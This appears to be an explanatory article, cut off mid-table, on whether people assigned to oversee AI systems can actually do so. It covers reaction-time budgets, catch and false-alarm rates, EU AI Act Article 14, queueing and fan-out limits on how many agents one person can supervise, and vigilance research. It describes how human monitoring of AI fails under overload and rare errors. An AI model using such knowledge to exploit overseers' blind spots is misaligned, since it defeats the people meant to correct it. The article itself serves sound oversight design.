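# Testing whether a person can actually perform an assigned role overseeing an AI system

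## What an oversight role requires of a person

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means assigning a person to watch an automated system and step in when it goes wrong. For example, a safety driver sits behind the wheel of a self-driving car, a recruiter reviews the shortlist from a CV-sorting program, and a software engineer approves or refuses each command from an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with only occasional human input. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 Dagstuhl seminar, defines oversight as a human activity "to monitor and intervene in AI-supported tasks", usually while the system is running, to reduce its risks sufficiently.

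In an oversight role, a person or post named by an organisation is responsible for noticing, judging and correcting what an automated system does. An organisation can create the role with one line in a procedure, but whether the person who holds it can do the job depends on how much time they get, what their screen shows them, how long they have been watching and what other work they have that hour. A developer can investigate all of this before release and can build on earlier research. In the seminar report by Langer and colleagues, Tim Miller and Liz Sonenberg point to a long line of research on people working with imperfect automation and conclude that many of the "new" problems of overseeing AI are not very new.

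### Notice, understand, decide, act

To correct an error, a person has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and then act. For example, a company might have an AI agent that pays supplier invoices and an accounts clerk who oversees it. A fraudster posing as a known supplier sends a new bank account number. The agent updates the record and queues a payment of €40,000. The bank releases the queue at a fixed time, after which the money is practically impossible to recover.

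The clerk may miss the change because it is one line among three hundred and she is on the phone, even though she would have recognised the fraud at once and known which button to press if she had seen it. She may see the line but wrongly take it for a routine update, since suppliers do change banks and this one did so last year. She may suspect fraud but let the payment go because her manager has complained twice this month about held payments and she isn't sure enough to risk a third complaint. Or she may decide to stop the payment but click "pause", which stops the agent from queuing new payments but doesn't affect the batch already waiting.

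The company's accounts look the same in all four cases, since the money is gone even though an overseer was on duty, but the fixes have little in common. A clearer display would help the clerk who missed the line but not the one whose button does not work. A developer who tests only whether the payment went out will therefore learn that the role failed, but not what to fix.

The Dagstuhl participants describe the conditions for effective oversight more abstractly. According to Langer and colleagues, the overseer needs epistemic access (the relevant information, in a form they can use), causal power over the system and its effects, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Epistemic access roughly corresponds to noticing and understanding, causal power to acting, and self-control and intentions mostly to deciding. The clerk who approves a suspicious payment to avoid a complaint has the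 information and the power, but her intentions no longer fit the role, partly because of her employer.

### In the loop, on the loop, and afterwards

A person is in the loop when the system can't act without their approval, and on the loop when it acts by itself but they can step in. So if a clerk overseeing payments looks away, a payment is delayed if she is in the loop, but goes out without her review if she is on the loop.

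Being in the loop is clearly safer for a single payment, but it may not be for a stream of them. Suppose the agent prepares 300 payments a day and the clerk works eight hours. Even without a break, she has only 96 seconds for each. If opening the supplier's file takes three minutes, checking every file would take her fifteen hours, so she will open a few and approve the rest without checking. The procedure still includes her approval, but for most payments she could have stepped in and didn't review enough to know whether she should.

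Both arrangements are live supervision, which takes place while the system works, and later review is a different job. Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, a legal scholar who contributed to the report by Langer and colleagues, separates oversight at run time from oversight at inspection time. She adds that checks can cover every output or only a sample, and can be routine or happen only when an affected person asks. A later reviewer is under little time pressure, but the harm may already have happened. A bank can reconsider a loan that it wrongly refused, although the refusal will have done the applicant some harm, but no review can undo a collision. A review the week after the €40,000 was stolen serves mainly to prevent another theft.

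### Time required and time available

Live supervision has a basic condition. The time available is the interval from the first sign of a problem to the moment when nobody can prevent the harm any longer. The time required is the interval that a person needs for the four steps together:

time required = time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act

The role can work only if the time required is less than the time available.

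The time available and the time required are both easy to get wrong. Say the false account number appears at 15:20 and the bank releases the batch at 15:30, which leaves ten minutes. The clerk has other duties and looks at the agent's queue every eight minutes, so she notices the change after zero to eight minutes, or four on average. She then needs five minutes: three to check the file, one to decide and one to place a hold. The average time required is nine minutes, and a planner who compared that with the ten available would approve the role. But even if she recognises the fraud every time and never fumbles, she will be too late whenever she takes more than five minutes to notice the change, which happens three times in eight.

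The clerk's task is feasible, meaning that a person can do it in the time available, but it is not reliable, meaning that different people can do it repeatedly under varying conditions. A demonstration by one rested, forewarned employee can show that a task is feasible but provides very little evidence that it is reliable. The US nuclear regulator draws the same distinction for actions that plant operators take by hand. The easiest fix is for the bank to release the batch at 15:35, which requires no change from the clerk. The longest possible sequence takes thirteen minutes, so she would then be in time whenever she looked.

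Timing starts at the first sign of a failure, which may not be an alarm. A silent failure, such as the changed account number, triggers no alarm, so the person has to find it unprompted. Noticing a failure might take seconds with an alarm, but without one it can take up most of the time available. Noticing is also the step whose length varies most with what else the person is doing. A timing exercise that begins when an alarm sounds leaves this step out.

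### Catching errors and raising false alarms

An overseer with plenty of time can still be bad at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. Three rates measure this ability. The catch rate is the share of errors that the overseer stops, and the miss rate is the share let through. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the overseer rejects. The catch rate has to be read alongside the false-alarm rate, because anyone can catch every error by rejecting every output.

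Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that grew out of work on radar and hearing, combines the rates into one measure of skill. It assumes that each output gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness, stronger on average for the wrong outputs, and that the reviewer rejects whatever exceeds a personal threshold. If the impressions from correct outputs and those from wrong outputs form two bell curves of equal width, the distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity:

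d' = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d' of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones.

Now suppose that a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and that four people review the whole set.

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs rejected (of 100) | Correct outputs rejected (of 900) | Approval rate | Decisions that were right | d' |
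|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80 | 20 | 90% | 96% | 2.85 |
| Rejects one in ten at random | 10 | 90 | 90% | 82% | 0 |
| Careful, with a stricter threshold | 95 | 102 | 80% | 89% | 2.85 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 90% | undefined |

The careful reviewer has a catch rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 2.2 per cent, which gives a d′ of 0.84 − (−2.01) = 2.85. The person who rejects at random has the same approval rate but no skill. The stricter reviewer is as skilled as the careful one but has an approval rate ten percentage points lower. So neither a stable approval rate nor a change in it shows whether a reviewer's skill has changed.

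The share of right decisions is also a flawed measure. The person who approves everything scores 90 per cent, higher than the strict and skilled reviewer's 89 per cent, because most outputs were correct to begin with. Sensitivity avoids this problem but does not show which threshold is best. The stricter reviewer stops 15 more errors but also holds up 82 more good outputs, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error does. It clearly is worthwhile when the errors are fraudulent payments of €40,000. Because z has no finite value at 0 or 100 per cent, researchers adjust the counts slightly before computing d' for someone who caught everything or nothing.

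If a better AI system produces only 10 wrong outputs in 1,000, the careful reviewer, with her two rates unchanged, rejects 8 of the wrong outputs and 22 correct ones. She now approves 97 per cent of the outputs, and most of her rejections are mistakes. Ten errors are also very few for estimating a catch rate, which is one reason testers use planted errors, known faults inserted to show whether the overseer catches them.

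These calculations require knowing which outputs were wrong. That is easy enough to establish for a payment to a fraudster, but it may not be for a hiring recommendation. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that fairness has several definitions and no decision procedure can satisfy all of them at once. Two competent testers could score the same reviewer differently because they disagree about what counts as an error.

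### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and safety components in transport. Article 14, which Langer and colleagues reprint in full, requires the provider (usually the developer) to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

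The provider must also supply the system in a way that enables the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it enough;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in a particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
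- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face from camera footage, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer (the organisation using the system) acts on it. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities can be exempt where EU or national law treats the double check as disproportionate. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

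The five abilities correspond fairly well to the four steps, from monitoring through to the stop button. But Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, no maximum false-alarm rate or response time, and no limit on shift length or cases per hour. Its duty concerns what the overseer is in a position to do, and a person who is well aware of automation bias can still accept a wrong output. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant". They also compare checklists with experiments as ways of testing.

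Many AI agents may fall outside the rule. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones, and they judge its oversight provisions ill-suited to systems built to run largely without people. The invoice-paying agent would probably not be high-risk, since paying suppliers is not among the high-risk uses the Act lists.

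Article 14 does not apply yet either. It was due to start applying to its first systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026 known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's listed areas of use, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that fall under EU product-safety law, such as the safety components of surgical robots. A high-risk system on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

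Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has requested and then listed in its Official Journal, is legally presumed to comply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By then they had published only one harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

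DIN, the German standards institute, published its edition of the draft standard on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The draft divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It also has clauses on four matters for which Article 14 gives no measure: the reaction timeframe, overload, cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and testing for automation bias.

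## Calculating and simulating the role before anyone is tested

Before recruiting participants, a developer can estimate reaction time and overload with human performance models, which are calculations or simulations that predict how quickly and accurately a person will do a task. Some can be worked out by hand and others need simulation software, but all are better at ruling a role out than at approving it. If even an ideal overseer who never tires or misreads anything would respond too late, the developer doesn't need to run an experiment.

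### A timeline of one intervention

In a timeline analysis, the analyst assigns a duration to each of the four steps and compares the total with the time available. For example, an AI agent that runs a shop's mailing list has scheduled an email with the wrong discount code to go to 80,000 customers in five minutes. The manager on duty needs, on average, 60 seconds to notice the mistake, 90 to understand it, 30 to decide what to do and 15 to cancel the email. The total is 195 seconds, which leaves 105 of the 300 seconds available.

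As with the fraudulent payment, the manager will sometimes intervene too late even though the average total is within the deadline. Suppose the four durations have standard deviations of 40, 30, 15 and 5 seconds. If they vary independently, their variances add up, and the total has a standard deviation of about 52 seconds. Assuming the total follows a bell curve, the manager misses the deadline about 2 per cent of the time. But a mistake that is hard to notice is probably also hard to understand. If all four steps lengthen together, the standard deviations add up instead, to 90 seconds, and she is late 12 per cent of the time. A planner therefore needs to know how the steps vary together as well as how long they take.

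Published experiments have measured how long drivers need to take back the wheel. For most office roles, a developer has to time staff on similar work or add up the times for smaller steps.

### Requests as a queue

A timeline follows one problem at a time, but a person who oversees several agents may get a second request while still reading the first. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, deals with this. Its main quantity is utilisation, the fraction of working time during which requests occupy the overseer:

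ρ = arrival rate × mean handling time

Suppose that one person oversees 12 AI agents. Each sends a request every 10 minutes on average and keeps working on other parts of its task while it waits. Together they send one request every 50 seconds. If a request takes 40 seconds to read and answer, ρ = 40/50 = 0.8. Under the simplest assumptions, the average time from request to answer is

mean time in the system = S / (1 − ρ)

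where S is the mean handling time. Here that is 40/0.2 = 200 seconds, and the request spends 160 of them waiting.

Although the person has 12 free minutes in every hour, an average request takes five times as long as reading it because requests arrive irregularly. Several come at once in a busy spell and none in a quiet one, and the person can't save idle minutes for later. With 15 agents, a request arrives every 40 seconds on average and ρ = 1. The person then has no spare time to clear the requests that build up during busy spells, so the backlog grows without limit. With 16 agents, 96 requests arrive in an hour and the person can answer 90, so about 50 are waiting at the end of an eight-hour shift.

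For oversight, the share of answers that come too late matters more than the average response time. Under the same assumptions, the share of requests still unanswered after t seconds is e^(−t/T), where T is the mean time a request spends in the system. If answers are needed within five minutes, a person overseeing 12 agents answers 22 per cent of requests too late. To keep that share below 1 per cent, the same person could oversee at most five agents.

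The calculation changes if agents pause while they wait. A paused agent can't send another request, so the number of waiting requests can't exceed the number of agents, just as a mechanic who looks after 12 machines can never have more than 12 broken ones. The table compares the two arrangements, assuming that each pausing agent works for an average of 10 minutes between requests.

| Agents | ρ if agents keep working | Mean time to answer | Answers later than 5 minutes | Share of time busy if agents pause | Mean time to answer if agents pause |
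|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 60 s | 0.7% | 31% | 52 s |
| 10 | 0.67 | 120 s | 8% | 59% | 78 s |
| 12 | 0.80 | 200 s | 22% | 69% | 95 s |
| 14 | 0.93 | 600 s | 61% | 78% | 118 s |
| 15 | 1.00 | grows without limit | rises towards 100% | 82% | 132 s |

Pausing is safer because a paused agent does no harm while its request waits, but it reduces output. With 30 pausing agents, the person works without a break and each agent is idle about half the time. An employer who pays for those agents then has a reason to press the person for faster answers.

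The formula S/(1 − ρ) assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that one person answers them in order, and that handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few long ones. It gives a long-run average, which a queue with ρ close to 1 can take many hours to reach. Real agents may well not send requests independently. If a shared service fails and all 12 agents ask for help at once, the last one waits eight minutes for its answer, even if the morning had been quiet.

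Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula that allows any distribution of handling times:

mean wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × S

Here c² is the variance of the handling time divided by the square of its mean. An exponential distribution has c² = 1, which gives the 160 seconds above. If every request took exactly 40 seconds, c² would be 0 and the wait would halve to 80 seconds. If nine requests in ten took 20 seconds and the tenth took 220, the mean would still be 40, but c² would be 2.25 and the wait would be 260 seconds. A developer who logs only the average handling time therefore can't predict the wait. Counting requests has a similar flaw. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) compares two patent applications that each count as one submission, although one has three claims and ten pages and the other has fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty cited references.

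Some of the long cases may be mistakes that the reviewer missed earlier. In an illustration by Bartolucci and Vivo, a task takes an hour on average by hand. With AI, people spend half an hour reviewing a draft, but 15 per cent of the drafts contain an error that they miss and that comes back as extra work. The average time per task falls to 0.85 hours, while c² rises from 0.10 to 1.25. If a new task arrives every two hours on average, the formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. AI shortens the wait only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive an hour, a rate at which the manual team is already close to its limit.

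*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, by risk level and time period. When requests exceed it, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. A queueing calculation gives a first estimate of that maximum, which should be well below ρ = 1. Some support for this comes from robotics, where Whetten, Goodrich and Guo simulated teams of operators supervising robots and found signs that people may be more effective below full capacity.

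### How many robots one person can run

Robotics researchers had already studied a similar limit, which they call fan-out, the number of robots one person can control at once. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can run while its operator ignores it. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) use the related idea of neglect tolerance to work out how much of an operator's free time can go to other robots.

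The basic limit follows in two steps. A robot runs alone for a neglect time NT and then needs the operator for an interaction time IT. While it runs, the operator can attend to NT/IT other robots. Adding the robot itself gives

fan-out = NT/IT + 1

With 10 minutes of neglect time and 40 seconds of interaction time, one operator could handle 600/40 + 1 = 16 robots. This assumes that each robot needs attention exactly when the operator finishes with the previous one, so no robot ever waits and the operator never rests.

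In 2004, Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* replaced neglect time with activity time, the time a robot makes effective progress after a command, and divided that by interaction time. The result equals the formula above if the robot keeps moving while it receives instructions, because its activity time is then NT + IT. Their example is a car, whose neglect time is close to zero because it moves almost only while somebody steers it, so one person can drive one car.

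Olsen and Wood changed the measure because their first attempt failed. They had placed simulated robots at random, given them random goals, and timed them until they arrived or got stuck. The resulting neglect times were much longer than in actual use, because operators often saw trouble ahead and redirected a robot early, or gave it only short commands because they didn't trust it with long ones. Interaction time also includes more than giving the command. The operator has to monitor all the robots and pick one, recall what it was doing, and solve its problem. Monitoring and recalling take longer as the fleet grows, so interaction time rises with the number of robots. The same is probably true of a programmer who moves between 12 coding agents, each in the middle of a different job. If so, a handling time of 40 seconds measured with one agent would be too low for 12.

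Later work on drones added the waiting time, WT, to the denominator:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

The wait depends on the number of agents, so a planner has to find the number at which the two sides of the equation are equal. With the waits from the pausing-agent queue, that number is about nine instead of 16. This is a rule of thumb and not a true limit, because a waiting agent takes up none of the person's time, and with nine agents the person is busy only 54 per cent of the time. However, waits stay short with nine agents but not with 16.

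Fan-out also depends on how much the operator trusts the robot. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) splits neglect time into how long the robot can manage alone and how long the operator believes it can. The robot's ability sets the upper bound on fan-out, and the achieved fan-out falls further below it as the operator's estimate becomes less accurate. The operator either returns too early and wastes attention, or returns too late and leaves a stuck robot idle. In the paper's experiment, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated fan-out.

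### Agents that compete for one person's answers

Fan-out and queueing formulas treat the flow of requests as fixed, but a developer can change when agents ask. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that each lack one piece of information, such as the longest acceptable delivery time for a purchase. In each period, an agent can search old records for the answer or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the person a question, and withdraw it if a search finds the answer first. The person is available with a certain probability and answers at most one question per period. Delays, searches, interruptions and answers all carry penalties, and the aim is to minimise the expected total.

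According to the paper, no fixed order of priority is always best. In its example, task A is urgent, but a search has a 75 per cent chance of settling it. Task B is less urgent, and a search has a 10 per cent chance of settling it. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can settle, the person should answer B first, because the search will probably settle A and leave the person free for the third task.

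Wang and colleagues propose a policy that estimates how much any two tasks would delay each other by sharing one person, and adds the delay each question causes to that question's cost. On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy's average cost was 0.07 per cent above the optimum. Its cost was 18 to 31 per cent lower than that of three simple rules, such as always asking. Compared with a policy that considers each agent separately, it reduced cost by 2.3 per cent with four tasks and 12.1 per cent with 48, so coordinating across agents helps more as one person takes on more of them. Errors in the inputs can raise the cost substantially, however: when the policy underestimated the person's availability by 0.2, its cost in the worst case was about 10 per cent above the optimum.

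The model also gives a reason not to judge agents by how rarely they ask. An agent with other work to do may do best to ask early, because the answer can arrive while it works. In one illustration, the probability that the person has to answer rises from 50 to 75 per cent when the agent has one more unit of other work.

Wang and colleagues then ran the policy with real language-model agents on purchasing tasks. The agents chose the right supplier all 640 times, and the policy had or tied for the lowest average cost in all four settings. However, a script played the human, and the model assumes that every answer is correct. The model can therefore help ration a person's attention, but it provides no evidence of how good a person's answers are when they give thirty in an hour.

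### Building up the handling time

When the overseer's screen exists only as a drawing, a keystroke-level model can estimate part of the 40 seconds in the queueing example. The analyst lists every action a practised user needs to take and adds up a standard time for each. With typical textbook values, an accounts clerk putting a suspicious payment on hold thinks (1.35 seconds), moves her hand to the mouse (0.4), points at the payment (1.1) and clicks (0.2). She then thinks again (1.35), points at the hold button (1.1) and clicks (0.2), which brings the total to 5.7 seconds. If the software requires a 20-character reason, returning to the keyboard, thinking and typing add 7.35 seconds, for a total of about 13. These totals are the times an expert needs if nothing goes wrong.

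The keystroke-level model belongs to a family of models called GOMS, short for goals, operators, methods and selection rules. A GOMS analysis sets out the user's goal, the elementary actions available, the sequences of actions that lead to the goal, and the rules for choosing between sequences. A developer can use it to compare two designs or work out how much time an extra safety check would add.

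Two older laws cover single reactions and movements. The Hick–Hyman law gives the time to choose among n equally likely responses as a + b × log₂(n + 1), where a and b are constants measured in experiments. Going from three options to seven raises the logarithm from 2 to 3, so if b is 0.15 seconds, the choice takes 0.15 seconds longer. Fitts's law, which has its own constants a and b, gives the time to reach a target of width W at distance D as a + b × log₂(2D/W), so halving the width of a stop button adds b seconds. These fractions of a second matter for an emergency stop in a moving vehicle but hardly matter for somebody who reads for half a minute. Both laws describe people who are ready and waiting for the signal, and an overseer often isn't.

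Times measured on one interface may not apply to another. Ulrich and Boring (2018), in *Expanding GOMS-HRA from Analog to Digital Human-Machine Interfaces*, checked this for a GOMS method designed for nuclear control rooms. They used timed steps from two simulator studies of operators starting up a turbine, 253 from conventional panels and 179 from digital screens. They sorted the steps into types such as looking for information, reading it, deciding and acting. The digital steps took longer overall, although decision times did not differ significantly. Steps that consisted only of moving between screens averaged 29.67 seconds, and the method had no category for them.

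Ulrich and Boring call the result inconclusive because the operators had long experience with the panels and only a short training session on the screens. It is still a reason to be cautious about standard times. At that pace, just finding the hold button on another screen would take the clerk more than twice the 13 seconds that the keystroke model allows for the whole task. Ulrich and Boring also cite a literature review that found THERP, an established method for estimating human error in nuclear plants, too optimistic about error rates with digital interfaces.

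Cognitive architectures also simulate the thinking between the key presses. They are programs with separate parts for seeing, remembering, deciding and moving, each with speeds and limits taken from psychological experiments. In ACT-R, one of the best known, the analyst writes down what a person knows about a task as facts and if–then rules. The program applies one rule at a time, about every 50 milliseconds, and retrieves a fact faster if it has used it recently or often. The output is a simulated sequence of glances, decisions and key presses, with a time for each and sometimes errors. Researchers have used ACT-R to predict, for example, how the number and quality of icons on a display affect how long people take to find one.

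These programs seem to predict speed better than accuracy. A related architecture, the queueing network-model human processor, treats the parts of the mind as stations in a network of queues. Researchers compared its predictions with an experiment on typing numbers, a much simpler task than judging whether an AI agent should delete a folder. The typical error was 3.68 per cent for response times but 35.10 per cent for accuracy.

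### Simulating the whole job

Task-network simulation combines such steps into a complete job. The US Army funds IMPRINT, the Improved Performance Research Integration Tool, which the American armed forces use to plan crews. The user draws the job as a network of tasks. For each task, the user enters a duration or range of durations, a chance of failure, and what happens next, which may be another attempt, and rates from 0 to 7 how heavily the task loads sight, hearing, thought and movement. The program then runs the job many times with random draws and reports how often the crew finishes in time, how long the job takes and how each person's predicted workload rises and falls. It can also adjust the results for stressors such as fatigue or heat.

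A small network for the accounts clerk shows what this adds to a timeline. If she has ten minutes to stop a payment and looks at the queue every eight, she is too late in 37.5 per cent of cases. If she also has to phone the supplier in one case in five, checking the file in those cases takes six minutes instead of three. She is then too late in 75 per cent of them, which raises the overall figure to 45 per cent. If she also presses "pause" instead of "hold" one time in twenty, her chance of stopping the payment falls from 55 to 52 per cent.

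A network this small can be solved exactly by hand. IMPRINT is for jobs with many tasks and several people, where interruptions and repeated attempts make hand calculation impractical. But a bigger simulation doesn't make its inputs more accurate. Someone still has to watch clerks at work to find out whether they press the wrong button one time in twenty.

### How much review a reliability target needs

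A company can also reduce the load by having a person check only some of the work. If an agent's stated confidence is a fair guide to its errors, the company can accept the confident answers and send the rest to a reviewer. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, calculate how much review a given target then requires. Let c be the share of cases that the company accepts without review, a the agent's accuracy on those cases, and h the share of reviewed cases that end up right. Then

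reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

They applied this to 16 AI systems and 750 clinical audit cases, with questions such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. For each system, they chose a confidence threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. To pass, a system and its reviewer together had to be right in at least 76 per cent of cases, even at the lower end of the margin of error.

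OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8 and 72.5 per cent. But GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2 per cent of cases to pass and Sonnet 5 only 29.6 per cent, because Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The gap widens when cases queue for review. Suppose 100 audits arrive in an eight-hour day and a review takes ten minutes on average. With Sonnet 5, the reviewer is busy 62 per cent of the time, and S/(1 − ρ) gives 26 minutes from arrival to answer. With GPT-5.4, which needs about a third more reviews, the reviewer is busy 82 per cent of the time and the delay roughly doubles, to 55 minutes.

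Some systems offered no workable division of labour. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values, and the only threshold that met the target sent every case to a person. GLM-5.2 scored 76.2 per cent with only 10.9 per cent of cases under review, but the margin of error was too wide for it to pass.

The weak point is h, the share of their cases that reviewers get right, which Chatrath and colleagues assumed to be 90 per cent without measuring it. They also calculated the lowest value of h at which each system would still pass, which was 67.7 per cent for Sonnet 5, 80.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 89.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna. These break-even values are probably the most useful numbers in the paper for somebody designing an oversight role, because the designer can test whether real reviewers reach them. Reviewers may find 89 per cent hard to reach, since they get the cases that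 the agent was least sure of, and these are likely to be harder than average.

### Whether the person reads carefully

Most of these methods take the quality of the person's judgement as an input, so they can make a careless overseer look better than a careful one. Suppose the overseer of the 12 agents stops reading and approves every request after five seconds. Every measure in the queueing model improves, with utilisation falling from 0.8 to 0.1 and the average time to answer from 200 seconds to less than six.

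Bartolucci and Vivo do bring part of this behaviour into their model. Their reviewer gets a rough impression of how risky each draft is, then weighs the cost of a missed error against the delay that checking would cause for everything else in the queue. She checks a draft only if its probability of error is above

threshold = θ / (κ × K)

where θ is the cost of taking up her time, κ is how quickly checking removes the risk, and K is the cost of a missed error. A busier queue raises θ and therefore the threshold. In their numerical example, she at first passes unchecked any draft with less than a 10.6 per cent chance of error. When risky drafts become more common, checking them makes the queue busier, and the threshold rises to 32.9 per cent. She needn't be lazy or biased for this to happen, since the model assumes that she makes the best use of her time. It is a prediction and not an observation,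 but it suggests that a tester should measure catch rates during busy periods as well as quiet ones. It also means that fast answers during a rush are ambiguous, because they may come from spare capacity or from skipped reading.

A queue also contains only the requests that agents send, so a silent failure does not increase ρ. The person can find one only by watching the agents between requests. With 12 agents and ρ = 0.8, she has one minute per agent per hour for this, in gaps that average 50 seconds. A developer can calculate how long the gaps are but needs experiments to find out what people notice in them.

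## Laboratory studies of long watches and rare errors

During the Second World War, radar and sonar operators tended to overlook faint signals near the end of a watch. Since then, psychologists have studied what people miss while they wait for something to go wrong. Their participants look for jumping clock hands or letters on a screen, which is very different from reviewing an AI agent's payments. But the experiments isolate long watches and rare errors, two conditions that many oversight roles share.

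### The clock test

Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, published the best-known experiment in 1948. Participants watched a blank clock face for two hours while a pointer moved round it one step a second. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps, and participants had to report it. About one movement in 150 was a double jump. After the first half-hour, participants caught 10 to 15 per cent fewer of these jumps, and detection fell further, but more slowly, over the rest of the session.

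Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, report that Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent it. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on participants' performance reduced or removed the decrement. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect, so a procedure's instruction to stay alert is unlikely to help much.

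A person on the loop is in a similar position to Mackworth's participants, but the double jump was over in a moment, whereas a changed bank account number stays on the clerk's screen until the batch goes out. In 1971 the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded from the evidence then available that detection does not fall over time when the signal stays in view. A developer can therefore keep each warning sign on display until somebody deals with it.

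### Why detection falls

Overload theories hold that performance declines during a long watch because watching is hard work and drains a limited mental resource. Underload theories hold that it declines because watching is monotonous and attention drifts. *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands*, a study of electrical brain stimulation, explains that adding tasks should steepen the decline if a resource is running out, whereas removing tasks should steepen it if boredom is the cause. Experimenters have found support for both theories. Extra demands steepen the decline, particularly after sleep loss, and people who report working mindlessly do worse when targets are rare. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out that early underload theories, which blamed low arousal, could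 not explain why people find watching tiring and stressful.

Klein and Feltmate expect several causes to operate at once, with each one's contribution varying by situation. A developer therefore can't assume that either reducing or increasing an overseer's workload will keep them alert.

Another explanation for the decrement is that people become less willing to report what they see. In signal detection terms, their threshold rises while their sensitivity stays the same. Participants may start out expecting too many targets, then report fewer as they learn how rare targets are. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supports this account. If it is right, part of the decrement comes from people learning the true error rate, and an overseer's performance may look better in the first hour on the job than in any later one.

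Researchers still dispute whether sensitivity falls as well. In 1995 See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions and found a loss of sensitivity in the vast majority, with an average effect size of 0.71. Thomson and colleagues later objected that such losses can be artefacts of how sensitivity is calculated. Suppose a reviewer catches 84 per cent of errors early in a session and 69 per cent late, and almost never raises a false alarm. If she sees 100 correct outputs in each half, the tester will probably record no false alarms in either. The usual adjustment replaces each zero with half a false alarm in 100, so the z-score of her false-alarm rate is −2.58 both times. Her measured sensitivity, d', then falls from 3.58 to 3.08. Yet she may only have become less willing to reject outputs. That would also lower her true false-alarm rate, but the recorded count was already zero and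 could not show the drop.

The clerk may also have stopped looking for a while. When researchers reanalysed a large study with a method that separates lapses from sensitivity, they found evidence of lapses rather than a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate accept that some measured losses of sensitivity are artefacts but think dismissing them all is unwarranted. In the 1970s Raja Parasuraman found a loss only when people had to compare each item with a remembered standard and events came at least every 2.5 seconds or so. See and colleagues found it in a wider range of tasks. A clerk who has to remember a supplier's old account number is making this kind of comparison, though at a slower pace. Showing both numbers side by side on the screen means she doesn't have to remember the old one.

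### How rarity raises the miss rate

In visual search experiments, participants must answer "present" or "absent" for every picture and can often take as long as they like. This is closer to approving actions in the loop. The main finding, called the prevalence effect, is that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that people miss targets more often when the targets are rare, using pictures somewhat like those that baggage screeners see. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), compared searches for rare and common targets, using tools among toys, fruit, birds and clothes. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* makes the same comparison for 141 people. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, studied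 the question in a hospital.

| Study | Missed when half the cases had a target | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues | 7% | 30% (1 case in 100) |
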